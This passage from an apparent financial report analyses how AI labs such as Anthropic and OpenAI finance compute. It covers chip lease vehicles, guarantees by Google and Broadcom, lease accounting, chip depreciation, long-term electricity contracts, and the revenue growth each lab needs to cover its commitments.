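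Oracle, which has a contract with OpenAI worth about $300bn, relies more on ordinary corporate bonds. It sold $18bn of them in September 2025, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45bn to $50bn that year from debt and new shares. Its bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including its profitable database business, so they have more protection than lenders to a single project. But that also means a problem with one customer could affect all of Oracle's lenders, including those who bought its bonds before it had a contract with OpenAI.

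### Leases with Google's support

Developers have borrowed $15.2bn to build five data centres for Anthropic. At each site, a project company owns the building and leases it to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Fluidstack is a young company, so Google has agreed to protect the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, except the last column, which is calculated from them.

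| Site | Developer | Capacity for computing, MW | Debt, $bn | Debt per MW, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 |
| **Total** | | **1,428** | **15.18** | **10.6** |

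Lenders provided over 50% more per megawatt at River Bend and Meridian Arc than at the other three sites. Those projects may cost more to build, or their developers may be putting in less of their own money, which would leave the lenders less protected against losses.

At Lake Mariner, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to TeraWulf's project companies, and those companies pay the lenders. Fluidstack's lease on each building lasts ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

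Google's protection for the lenders starts only when the lease does. Until then, they rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, which helps explain why they charged 7.75%, two percentage points more than the rate on the A2 chip notes. Interest on the $3.2bn comes to $248m a year.

Anthropic has since started leasing directly from developers such as TeraWulf, with which it signed a 20-year lease in Kentucky worth about $19bn. Anthropic's own promise to pay was evidently not enough. Cape Fear Advisors noted that TeraWulf expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the payments but did not identify the guarantor.

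Epoch AI added the five sites' debt to the $34.5bn for chips and concluded that financing is unlikely to be what limits AI computing in the near term. Lenders had committed nearly $50bn to a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9bn. But only the $4.5bn of junior chip notes, 9% of the total, clearly came without support from Google or Broadcom. The deals show that lenders will finance a lab when a richer company shares the risk. The $63bn vehicle will be a better test of Anthropic's own credit if it includes the $18bn of junior debt planned in early October. That would be four times as much junior debt as in the first vehicle.

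### When a lease becomes a liability

A tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins. It then adds a liability equal to the present value of its future payments (their worth today at a given interest rate) and an asset of about the same size for the right to use the property.

If a lab signs a lease in 2026 for chips that arrive in 2028, and agrees to five annual payments of about $8.5bn, the payments have a present value of $35bn at a 7% discount rate. The lab's balance sheet shows nothing for two years and then a $35bn liability. Until the chips arrive, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts, probably as the full $42.7bn of payments. The rule exists because a tenant doesn't yet owe rent for something the landlord hasn't delivered and may never deliver.

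At the end of 2025, Anthropic had signed $50.2bn of leases that had not yet begun. Six months later, the figure was $321.4bn. Those leases start between 2026 and 2028, so the liabilities on Anthropic's balance sheet will soon be far larger even if it signs no more leases.

OpenAI had less than $750m of lease liabilities in March, probably in part because many of its contracts are not leases. A contract counts as a lease only if the customer controls particular equipment. If a cloud company can decide which machines do the work, the customer is buying a service and records the cost as it uses the service. Such a contract may never appear as a lease liability, even if the customer can't cancel it.

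Under a separate rule, a company must include a chip vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it directs the vehicle's most important activities and has a significant share of the vehicle's gains or losses. Cape Fear Advisors observed that the parties chose a structure that kept the debt off Anthropic's books. But once the chips arrive, Anthropic must record a liability for the rent, which has to repay nearly all of that debt, so the structure reduces its reported liabilities less than it appears to.

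Leases can also make a lab's cash burn look smaller than it is. US accounting rules treat a lease as a finance lease, which is close to a purchase on credit, if it covers most of the equipment's useful life or the payments add up to nearly all of its value. In the $35bn example, the first year's rent of $8.5bn would count as $2.5bn of interest and $6.1bn of debt repayment. Companies report the repayment under financing, not operations, so a lab that calculated its cash burn from operating cash flow and equipment purchases alone would leave out $6.1bn that it had paid. As more leases begin, readers of Anthropic's accounts will need to add these repayments to its cash burn.

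### What are used chips worth?

If a lab stops paying, how much the lenders recover depends on what someone else would pay for the chips. The table compares the remaining debt in the $35bn example with three hypothetical paths for the chips' resale value.

| End of year | Debt left, $bn | Value falls evenly over six years, $bn | Value falls 30% a year, $bn | Value halves every year, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
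| 1 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 24.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 23.3 | 17.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 17.5 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

If the chips' value falls evenly over six years, selling them would always cover the debt, though only just at first. If it falls by 30% a year, lenders would be about $5bn short after two years but covered after four. If it halves every year, the shortfall would reach nearly $14bn after two years. Fast repayment protects the lenders. With a ten-year loan, the vehicle would still owe $23.8bn after four years, far more than the chips would fetch in any of these cases.

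Investors disagree about how quickly AI chips lose value. The dispute began with depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over its useful life. Cloud companies commonly depreciate their servers over five or six years. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that AI chips last only two or three years, so the big cloud companies were overstating their profits. A company that owns $35bn of chips would record an annual cost of $5.8bn if it depreciated them over six years, or $11.7bn over three.

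Burry's argument depends on how quickly chips improve. A working chip can be uneconomic if a newer one does far more with the same electricity. When power is scarce, a data centre may do better to remove old chips and use their power for new ones. Amazon gave this view some support in 2025, when it shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing quickly.

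Nvidia replied that its customers' four-to-six-year estimates reflect how long they actually use its chips, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used. Owners can move older chips from training to less demanding work, such as running smaller models. The shortage of compute in 2026 also supports Nvidia's position, because it makes even old chips worth renting. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid well above its usual price for compute it could get at short notice.

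Nvidia has the better evidence about how long chips remain useful, but lenders need to know what the chips would sell for after a default. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, which would also make old chips cheap. A single default would put more than a gigawatt of used chips on the market at once. Anthropic's chips are TPUs, and fewer companies have the software and experience to use them than to use Nvidia's chips. Google might want them, but as the obvious buyer it could bargain for a low price.

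Broadcom's maximum payment is public, but none of the filings that Cape Fear Advisors examined gives a resale value for the chips, so nobody outside the deal can work out Broadcom's likely loss.

Depreciation affects the labs indirectly, through rent. An owner that expects its chips to lose value quickly has to charge more, so if Burry is right, the labs will pay more for the next generation of compute.

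### The labs' own plans to borrow

OpenAI arranged a $4bn credit line with banks in October 2024 but had no debt outstanding in March 2026. Wallstreetcn reported on 8 October that Broadcom was planning to raise $30bn of debt for OpenAI. If that deal follows the pattern of Anthropic's, a special-purpose vehicle will borrow the money and OpenAI will pay rent.

Anthropic has borrowed more directly, mostly from its suppliers. Besides the notes for its chip rent, it has a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be in May 2029. According to terms Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's filings, now that Anthropic is public, Amazon receives ordinary shares when Anthropic draws on the facility. This makes the facility closer to an agreed sale of shares than to a loan.

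Anthropic told investors that capital spending and commitments such as leases will make up a growing part of its investment in compute. After its IPO, it could afford to buy $35bn of chips outright, which would save more than $6bn of interest over five years compared with a lease at 6%. But it would have to pay the full $35bn upfront, and it already has about $70bn of other commitments due within a year.

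## How do long-term electricity commitments add to fixed costs?

Electricity accounts for only about 5% of the yearly cost of running AI chips. But labs and their landlords sign electricity contracts that last up to 20 years, and some payments continue even when a data centre uses no power.

Utilities charge large customers for both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity a customer uses, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data centre that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one MWh. Capacity is the most power the customer can draw at once, measured in megawatts. The utility must build enough lines and substations to supply that maximum, so it may charge for capacity the customer never uses.

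### Who signs for the power

AI labs rarely buy electricity directly from a utility. When Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company arranges the electricity and includes its cost in the price. When a lab leases a building, the landlord usually signs with the utility and recovers the cost from the lab, in the rent or as a separate charge.

Two cooperatives supply the power for Anthropic's leased site in Hawesville, Kentucky. According to the energy plan that TeraWulf submitted to the state in August 2026, Big Rivers buys electricity on the regional wholesale market and sells it to Kenergy, the local distributor. Kenergy sells it to Justified DataPower, a TeraWulf subsidiary. Cape Fear Advisors found in TeraWulf's filings that a different subsidiary leases the data centre to Anthropic. The cooperatives have no contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying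 rent, they would have to pursue a TeraWulf subsidiary that might have little other income.

Anthropic has taken on some power costs more directly. It guaranteed up to $500m of payments under one US landlord's power purchase contract, according to Global Data Center Hub. At some planned sites with their own gas generators, Anthropic will also pay for the fuel, with no cap on the price.

### Contracts to buy electricity

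A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity on agreed terms, often from a particular plant. It can protect the buyer from rising prices, but it may commit the buyer to electricity it no longer needs.

Suppose a lab agrees to buy a gigawatt of power around the clock at $60 per MWh, which comes to $526m a year, and then closes the data centre. If it can resell the electricity for $40 per MWh, it loses $20 per MWh, or $175m a year. Unused power is easier to resell than unused AI chips because homes and factories need it too.

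Under the Hawesville contract, by contrast, Big Rivers passes on the market cost of electricity dollar for dollar, so TeraWulf's subsidiary pays less if the data centre uses less, but more if market prices rise. The contract covers up to 482 MW and runs for 15 years, with five-year extensions.

TeraWulf expects Kentucky's 6% sales tax on the electricity to raise about $14m a year, which implies a bill of roughly $233m, or $55 per MWh at constant full use. Transmission charges and the cooperatives' fees make up about $26m of that bill. These depend mainly on reserved capacity and peak demand, and the rate per kilowatt for the largest fee rises if demand falls. The subsidiary must also pay for generating capacity one year at a time. Most of the remaining cost depends on use, so a 15-year contract doesn't commit the subsidiary to 15 years of full bills.

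The subsidiary must give the cooperatives collateral, either money or a bank's promise of payment, that they can claim if it doesn't pay. The collateral must equal twice the highest expected monthly bill, or around $40m, and the subsidiary must separately prepay or secure each year's capacity charges. Kentucky's regulator had not yet approved the contract when TeraWulf submitted its plan.

### Minimum charges in Ohio

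A utility tariff is a published set of prices and terms for a class of customers. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to introduce a tariff for new data centres (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, and had stopped connecting new data centres because it needed to build so many new lines.

The tariff applies to new data centres of at least 25 MW. A customer can take up to four years to reach full capacity, followed by eight years at that level. It must pay a minimum-demand charge, which covers a set share of its reserved capacity even if it uses less. For the largest sites that share is 85%, up from 65% under the previous tariff, according to the law firm Vorys.

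AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets a lower minimum percentage for smaller sites. Under its formula, a 50 MW data centre must pay for at least 36.25 MW, or 72.5%, and the full 85% applies only above about 117 MW.

The rule's 85% minimum applies to the capacity that AEP Ohio provides, and customers buy the electricity itself separately. The trade publication Utility Dive overstated the rule when it described it as making data centres pay for at least 85% of the energy they expect to need.

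The table shows the minimum for a 500 MW data centre that takes four years to reach full capacity. It uses a round figure of $10 per kilowatt per month instead of AEP Ohio's actual rate.

| Year of contract | Reserved capacity, MW | Minimum billed, MW | Minimum charge, $m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 212.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 325 | 276.3 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 400 | 340.0 | 40.8 |
| 4 | 450 | 382.5 | 45.9 |
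| 5 to 12 | 500 | 425.0 | 51.0 |
| **Total over 12 years** | | | **553** |

The customer must provide collateral or a guarantee for half of that total, about $277m, when it signs. It is exempt only if it is rated at least A− by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has such ratings, so each would have to post the collateral or get a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

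A customer can leave three years early, but the exit fee equals the 36 months of minimum charges it would have owed anyway, so it saves nothing. It can instead ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, though the other company can't pay for the transfer. A customer that cancels before its connection is ready must reimburse AEP Ohio for everything spent on building it.

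Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others backed a rival settlement, which PUCO rejected. The 85% minimum and the 12-year maximum were still in force in March 2026, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Data centres that already had contracts are exempt, but AEP Ohio has warned that its pending rate case could end this exemption.

A 2025 regulatory update from EPRI, a power research institute, listed a rate case in Virginia and a legislative proposal in California that address the same problem. Virginia's regulator then approved 14-year terms for Dominion's large new customers, starting in 2027. These customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their contracted generating capacity. Dominion's minimum therefore helps pay for power plants as well as lines, unlike AEP Ohio's.

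### Generating power on site

A data centre can also have its own power plant. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, an equipment supplier, for $3.4bn. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Financial Times called it the largest direct investment in generating equipment by an AI company. The generators should become available within two years.

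The price works out at $2bn per gigawatt. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, that is $189m a year, or about $22 per MWh if the generators run constantly. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units and the generators burn 8.5 million units per MWh, fuel adds another $34. The total of $56 is close to the price of grid electricity, but it excludes maintenance and the spare generators a site needs to cover breakdowns.

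Fuel is the riskier part, because if the gas price doubled to $8, the extra cost would be nearly $300m a year per gigawatt. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns on data centres' environmental effects, estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracted power. If Anthropic paid for all that fuel, the price increase would cost it about $745m a year, or about 1% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter.

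Anthropic may also struggle to get enough gas at any price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that the company warned investors about pipeline bottlenecks at these sites. Hong added that the company expects more competition for the same gas and pipelines as other data centres install generators.

### What a gigawatt costs each year

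A gigawatt used all year (8,760 hours) comes to 8.76 million MWh, which costs about $526m at $60 per MWh. Each $10 change in the price per MWh changes the annual cost by about $88m.

The building costs much more. 22V Research (2026) estimated that Anthropic can rent a building with a power connection for $2m per megawatt a year, but actual contracts cost slightly more. The Hawesville lease that TeraWulf (2026) announced in July is worth about $19bn over 20 years for 401 MW of computing capacity, or $2.4m per megawatt a year. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf expands data center partnership with Fluidstack* describes a 25-year contract at Abernathy in Texas that works out at $2.3m per megawatt a year.

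The table compares these costs with the price of the chips. For one gigawatt, it uses the earlier example of $35bn of chips financed over five years at 7%. For Hawesville, it applies the same terms to TeraWulf's estimate of about $10bn for the computing equipment.

| Yearly cost, $bn | One gigawatt | Hawesville (401 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8.5 | 2.44 |
| Building | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 0.23 |
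| **Total** | **11.0** | **3.62** |
| **Electricity's share** | **5%** | **6%** |

Electricity takes a larger share at Hawesville partly because the site needs 482 MW from the grid to run 401 MW of computing equipment. Cooling and other systems use the rest. TeraWulf's announcement doesn't make clear whether its rent already includes the electricity. If it does, the share would be nearer 7%.

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running the data centre by only about 5% to 7%. If a lab can't pay its bills, the cause is therefore far more likely to be the cost of its chips and buildings than the cost of its power.

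### Promises to cover grid costs

The labs have also promised to pay for some of the effects of their demand on other people's bills. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic committed to paying the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need, through its monthly charges. It also committed to covering price rises its demand causes and cutting its power use when the grid is under strain. These commitments apply directly to data centres that partners develop for Anthropic's own use, but not to much of the compute it rents from cloud companies.

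OpenAI made a similar promise in January 2026. In March, OpenAI and xAI joined Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in signing a White House pledge to pay for the new power and grid upgrades their data centres require. Such pledges are much harder to enforce than a tariff, which a utility can apply through its bills.

The upgrades would probably add little to a lab's costs. If they cost $1bn per gigawatt, paying for them over 15 years at 7% would add $110m a year, about 1% of the total in the table. Price effects are harder to estimate, because experts would have to work out what everyone's bills would have been without the data centre.

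Some power deals also involve labs investing in the companies that build their sites. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500m in SB Energy in January 2026, and SB Energy is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Texas. 22V Research compared OpenAI's work with SB Energy, and another project in Georgia, to Anthropic's strategy of renting buildings directly. xAI has relied on gas turbines at its Memphis data centres, and the county approved 15 of them in July 2025.

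### What late power costs

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7bn a month in the third quarter of 2026. It probably had around four gigawatts of computing capacity, since Parekh gives totals of 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 5 for 2026. That is roughly $1.4bn of revenue a month per gigawatt. Parekh, drawing on The Information, put the gain from opening capacity a month early at a similar $1.3bn.

At that rate, a one-month delay to a gigawatt of capacity would cost Anthropic more in lost revenue than it would spend on electricity in two and a half years. Paying $120 per MWh instead of $60 would cost only 11 days' revenue each year. Expensive power can therefore be worth buying if it lets a data centre open sooner.

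This holds only while customers are waiting for more compute. Anthropic also uses much of its capacity for research, so another gigawatt might not bring in the average revenue per gigawatt. If demand weakened, opening late could save money, provided the rent hadn't started.

The worst case is that chips arrive before the power to run them. If rent on the chips starts on delivery, a lab could pay about $700m a month for a gigawatt of idle equipment. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by securing buildings before it orders chips.

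Sites with existing connections can avoid much of the wait. An aluminium smelter at Hawesville once used about 480 MW continuously, so the site already had most of the lines and substations it needed, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026 and expects to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027.

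Delays at other companies could leave Anthropic short of compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that $213.8bn of Anthropic's commitments depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3bn of that by September 2027. In 2027, xAI could withdraw the capacity it supplies to Anthropic before the replacement capacity has power.

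### Contracts that outlast the chips

Anthropic's longest power and building contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

| Contract | Length |
|---|---|
| Many of Anthropic's largest customers | No long-term commitment |
| Compute from xAI | To May 2029 at the latest for the first deal, with 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Chip leases through Broadcom | 5 years |
| Cloud contracts with Google and Amazon | About 7 and 10 years |
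| AEP Ohio's data-centre tariff | Up to 12 years |
| Electricity for Hawesville | 15 years, then five-year extensions |
| Hawesville building lease | 20 years |
| Some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data-centre deals | 20 years, with annual price rises |

At the yearly costs for one gigawatt, a lab that signs for five years of chips and 20 years of building and power commits to about $43bn for the chips, $40bn for the building and $10.5bn for electricity. Electricity is 5% of the yearly cost but 11% of the total commitment. If the lab did not replace the chips after five years, it would still owe about $38bn for the building and power.

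Annual price rises would add to that. If the power charge rose by 2% a year, it would be 46% higher in the final year than in the first, and the 20-year total would be $12.8bn.

A shorter lease with options to extend would reduce the mismatch. Hut 8, a data-centre developer, signed a 15-year lease in Texas worth at least $9.8bn with a tenant it described only as having a strong credit rating. The tenant can extend the lease three times, by five years each time, which would bring its value to $25.1bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The tenant can wait 15 years before deciding whether it needs the building for another five.

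Global Data Center Hub argues that lenders to a gas plant built for Anthropic depend on Anthropic paying for 20 years, because the plant has far less resale value than chips. This is a fair concern about a plant that serves only one data centre, since its owner could move the generators but would lose most of what it spent on the pipeline and installation. The argument is too pessimistic for a plant that can sell to the grid, because generators last much longer than chips and many other customers want electricity.

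## How fast must revenue grow to cover the commitments?

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 28% to 36% a year to cover the payments it has committed to make by the end of 2030. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's plans depend on much faster growth. It forecasts that revenue will triple in 2027, and it would then need growth of about 49% a year to reach its 2030 target. Even so, it expects to burn $278bn between 2026 and 2030.

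### The cash-gap model

A lab's cash gap is the money it has to find each year from somewhere other than its customers:

cash gap = committed payments + other cash costs − revenue

A negative gap is a surplus. The lab fails when its gaps add up to more than its starting cash plus whatever it can raise. The coverage ratio uses the same quantities:

coverage ratio = (revenue − other cash costs) ÷ committed payments

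A lab with $100bn of committed payments and a coverage ratio of 0.7 can pay $70bn from its own business, so its cash gap is $30bn.

Annual shortfalls add up, so a lab can fail because its revenue arrives late, even if that revenue would eventually have been enough. Suppose a lab has $10bn in cash, owes $10bn a year under its contracts and spends another $4bn a year on everything else. It expects revenue of $8bn in the first year, $12bn in the second and $18bn in the third. The table compares that plan with the same growth starting a year late.

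| Year | Planned revenue, $bn | Gap, $bn | Total gap, $bn | Late revenue, $bn | Gap, $bn | Total gap, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | −4 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 14 |

If revenue arrives on schedule, the total gap peaks at $8bn and the lab needs no new money. With the delay, it runs out of cash in the second year and needs $4bn of new money to survive the third. It would have to ask for that money just after missing its forecast, when investors are least likely to provide it.

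### What Anthropic needs

Anthropic spent $9.9bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, neither of which used cash, its other costs were about $4.6bn (27% of revenue), or $18.4bn annualised.

If the whole compute bill counts as committed payments, Anthropic's coverage ratio was about 1.40 in the second quarter, when compute took only 48% of revenue, and about 1.25 in the third. Anthropic's sales therefore covered its compute bill in both quarters, with some money left over.

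Anthropic has $70.7bn of commitments falling due in the year to September 2027, about 1.8 times its annualised compute bill. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $68bn a year, the coverage ratio would fall to 0.70 and Anthropic would be $21bn short over the year.

The revenue growth needed to close the gap depends on Anthropic's other costs. The table assumes either that these stay at $18.4bn a year however much Anthropic sells, or that they remain at 27% of revenue, which leaves 73 cents of each new dollar of sales for the committed payments. It shows the revenue that would bring the coverage ratio to 1 in each period, excluding compute that Anthropic has not yet signed for.

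| | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed payments per year, $bn | 71 | 117 |
| Revenue needed per year if other costs stay fixed, $bn | 89 | 136 |
| Revenue needed per year if other costs stay at 27% of revenue, $bn | 97 | 161 |
| Needed revenue compared with $68bn | 31% to 43% higher | 2.0 to 2.4 times |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 11% a quarter to total $89bn over the first 12 months, or by about 15% a quarter to total $97bn. The company could therefore meet either target even if its quarterly growth fell to a third of the latest rate.

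Over the period to the end of 2030, steady revenue growth of 28% a year would cover Anthropic's payments if other costs stayed fixed, and revenue in 2030 would be about $180bn. If those costs rose with revenue, 36% growth would cover the payments, and revenue in 2030 would be about $225bn. In both cases Anthropic would run short in the early years. If the payments from October 2027 are spread evenly, the shortfalls would total around $50bn by autumn 2029, after which revenue would overtake the payments.

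Revenue probably needs to grow by between 28% and 36%. The cloud companies' cut of Anthropic's sales rises with revenue, but salaries and office rents don't have to rise as fast.

These sums exclude compute that Anthropic will have to pay for under arrangements without a fixed price. It could cost another $150bn to $175bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is $25bn more than the estimate for future chip capacity in Anthropic's October filing. If the full $175bn fell due by the end of 2030, the revenue growth needed would rise to between 43% and 53% a year. Some of it will probably fall due later, because Anthropic expects deliveries to continue into 2031.

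### How long could Anthropic last without growth?

The $146.6bn that Anthropic had available at the end of September and the $117.6bn from its November share sale add up to about $264bn.

Anthropic could go more than four years without revenue growth and still pay for what it has signed, provided that it bought nothing else. If its revenue stayed at $68bn a year, it would owe $452bn under its contracts by the end of 2030 and could pay $210bn of that from its own business. The remaining $242bn is slightly less than the money it has available.

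This resilience comes mainly from investors. Without the November share sale, Anthropic would run out of money in the summer of 2029 under the same calculation. Even with the sale, a lasting halving of revenue would exhaust the money by early 2030 if other costs also halved, and by autumn 2029 if they didn't.

Revenue could fall that far. EconoTimes reported that 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, which customers can reduce without cancelling. The calculation is still useful because it shows that slower growth would threaten Anthropic's plans for new models long before it threatened payment of the existing contracts, while a collapse in sales would threaten both.

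### OpenAI's forecast, one year late

Dina reported in December that OpenAI expects revenue of $35bn in 2026 and about $105bn in 2027. In its July presentation, OpenAI forecast $350bn for 2030, according to Stan. Revenue would have to grow about 49% a year to get from the 2027 figure to the 2030 one. The forecasts come from documents written months apart, so OpenAI may since have changed the 2030 figure.

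Over the whole plan, the presentation puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $856bn and cash burn at $278bn. If OpenAI pays the full $856bn itself, its business covers $578bn, a coverage ratio of 0.68. If partners pay for some of the construction, the ratio is lower, because the same $278bn gap is a larger share of OpenAI's smaller payments. Investors and lenders would therefore have to provide at least 32% of the money for OpenAI's compute, even if revenue grew tenfold on schedule.

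The table shows what happens if all revenue from 2027 onwards arrives one year late. The planned figures for 2028 and 2029 assume steady growth and are not OpenAI's own.

| Year | Planned revenue, $bn | One year late, $bn | Shortfall, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 2027 | 105 | 35 | 70 |
| 2028 | 157 | 105 | 52 |
| 2029 | 234 | 157 | 77 |
| 2030 | 350 | 234 | 116 |
| **Total** | **881** | **566** | **315** |

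A one-year delay would leave OpenAI's total revenue through 2030 $315bn short of plan, whatever the planned figures for 2027 to 2029. OpenAI would still earn those amounts by the end of 2030, each a year late. It would lose the $350bn it expected in 2030 but earn 2026's $35bn again in 2027.

That is more than the $278bn OpenAI planned to burn over the five years. If its costs didn't change, its burn would more than double, to $593bn.

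The assumption that OpenAI earns only $35bn in 2027 is too harsh, because its annualised revenue had already reached about $50bn in September 2026 and sales would have to fall. But a milder assumption, that revenue stays at $50bn in 2027 and then follows the plan a year late, gives nearly the same result, with a total shortfall of $300bn.

OpenAI should start 2027 with about $97bn in cash, including the $11bn that investors sent in November. If its revenue that year were $50bn instead of $105bn and it didn't cut spending, it would burn $95bn instead of $40bn. Its cash would be almost gone by the end of 2027, instead of lasting until the autumn of 2028 or later.

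### Which costs would fall with revenue?

Some of OpenAI's costs would fall automatically if its revenue were a year late. Cloud partners and app stores take a percentage of sales, card companies charge for each payment, and sales staff earn commission. OpenAI would also need less compute to serve customers, but it would save money only if its contracts let it buy less.

A lab whose revenue falls short could cut other costs, such as marketing, hiring and research. These savings take time, and cuts to research could leave it with weaker models and even less revenue later. The lab's take-or-pay minimums and rent on delivered chips would stay the same.

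OpenAI's plan gives a rough idea of the possible savings. It projects revenue of $881bn and cash burn of $278bn, which implies cash costs of $1,159bn. Compute and infrastructure account for $856bn of those costs, leaving about $303bn for everything else, or 34 cents per dollar of revenue.

| What falls with revenue | Shortfall over five years, $bn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 315 |
| All costs except compute, by 34 cents per lost dollar | 207 |
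| Those costs and compute for customers, by another 40 cents | 81 |

The 40 cents is an assumption taken from the hypothetical lab with $24bn in the bank. If OpenAI could cut only its costs outside compute, a one-year delay would still increase its planned burn by about three-quarters. If it could also avoid paying for compute its customers didn't need, the delay would be expensive but probably survivable. The difference between the two cases is about $126bn and depends on cancellation terms that OpenAI and its main suppliers have not disclosed.

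The reason for the delay also matters. If customers use the models less than OpenAI expected, the company needs less compute. But if usage meets expectations and competition has forced prices down, OpenAI must serve the same demand for less money, and even flexible compute contracts won't help much.

### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument about revenue arriving late in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reported by Fortune (2026) in February. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10bn and had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach $100bn at the end of 2026 and $1tn at the end of 2027. Because a data centre takes one or two years to build, Anthropic would have had to order the compute to support $1tn of revenue almost immediately.

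Suppose a company expected its revenue to grow tenfold a year and committed to $1tn of compute a year on that basis. If growth came one year late, it would have $100bn of revenue to pay a $1tn bill. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would have $250bn. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with $800bn of revenue, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against it.

The $800bn case is less certain than he suggested, because a company with that much revenue might persuade investors to cover a $200bn gap for a year. It would also be strange to commit all expected revenue to compute and leave nothing for staff. The argument still holds for the larger errors, because no investor could fill a gap of $750bn or $900bn in a single year.

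A lab can protect itself against a revenue shortfall by planning for a profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and 27% on other cash costs. If a lab planned for those proportions, and its compute spending was fixed while its other costs moved with revenue, its revenue could fall about 20% below the forecast before it burned any cash.

That protection covers a one-year delay only if planned growth is modest, because the same delay causes a larger shortfall when a lab plans to grow faster. A lab that expects revenue to grow by 26% in a year and gets no growth earns about 79% of its forecast, which is just enough. With no growth, a lab that expected revenue to triple earns a third of its forecast, and one that expected it to grow tenfold earns a tenth.

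Amodei was much less sure when the revenue would arrive than when the technology would. He thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive within one or two years but could take another one to five years to bring in trillions of dollars. A newly discovered drug, for example, still needs testing, manufacture and approval. A lab could therefore be right about what its models will do and still go bankrupt because customers adopted them later than it expected.

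Patel objected that a lab with such models should want as much compute as possible, since it could improve its own research with any capacity its customers didn't need. A lab that held back might also fall behind a rival that didn't. Amodei agreed that extra compute would help, but replied that the rival might go bankrupt first. He also thought each additional dollar spent on training improves the model less than the one before.

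Both points are reasonable, but research doesn't cover lease payments until it produces better models that earn money. Spare compute can help a lab only if investors will fund the lab until then, so Patel's objection is strongest for a lab inside a profitable company such as Google.

A lab can also buy too little compute. It may then lose customers, have to choose between serving them and training its next model, or have to buy expensive short-term compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter would have been about $1.8bn lower. That figure is a rough estimate of what the shortage cost, because price cuts also raised compute's share of revenue, and it excludes revenue lost from any customers Anthropic turned away.

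A company with Anthropic's cash can survive a cost of $1.8bn a quarter, though it would be unpleasant. Ordering far too much compute can bankrupt a lab, so a lab should generally prefer to order too little. The reason to do so is weaker when short-term compute is unavailable at any price, because the lab could then permanently lose its best customers.

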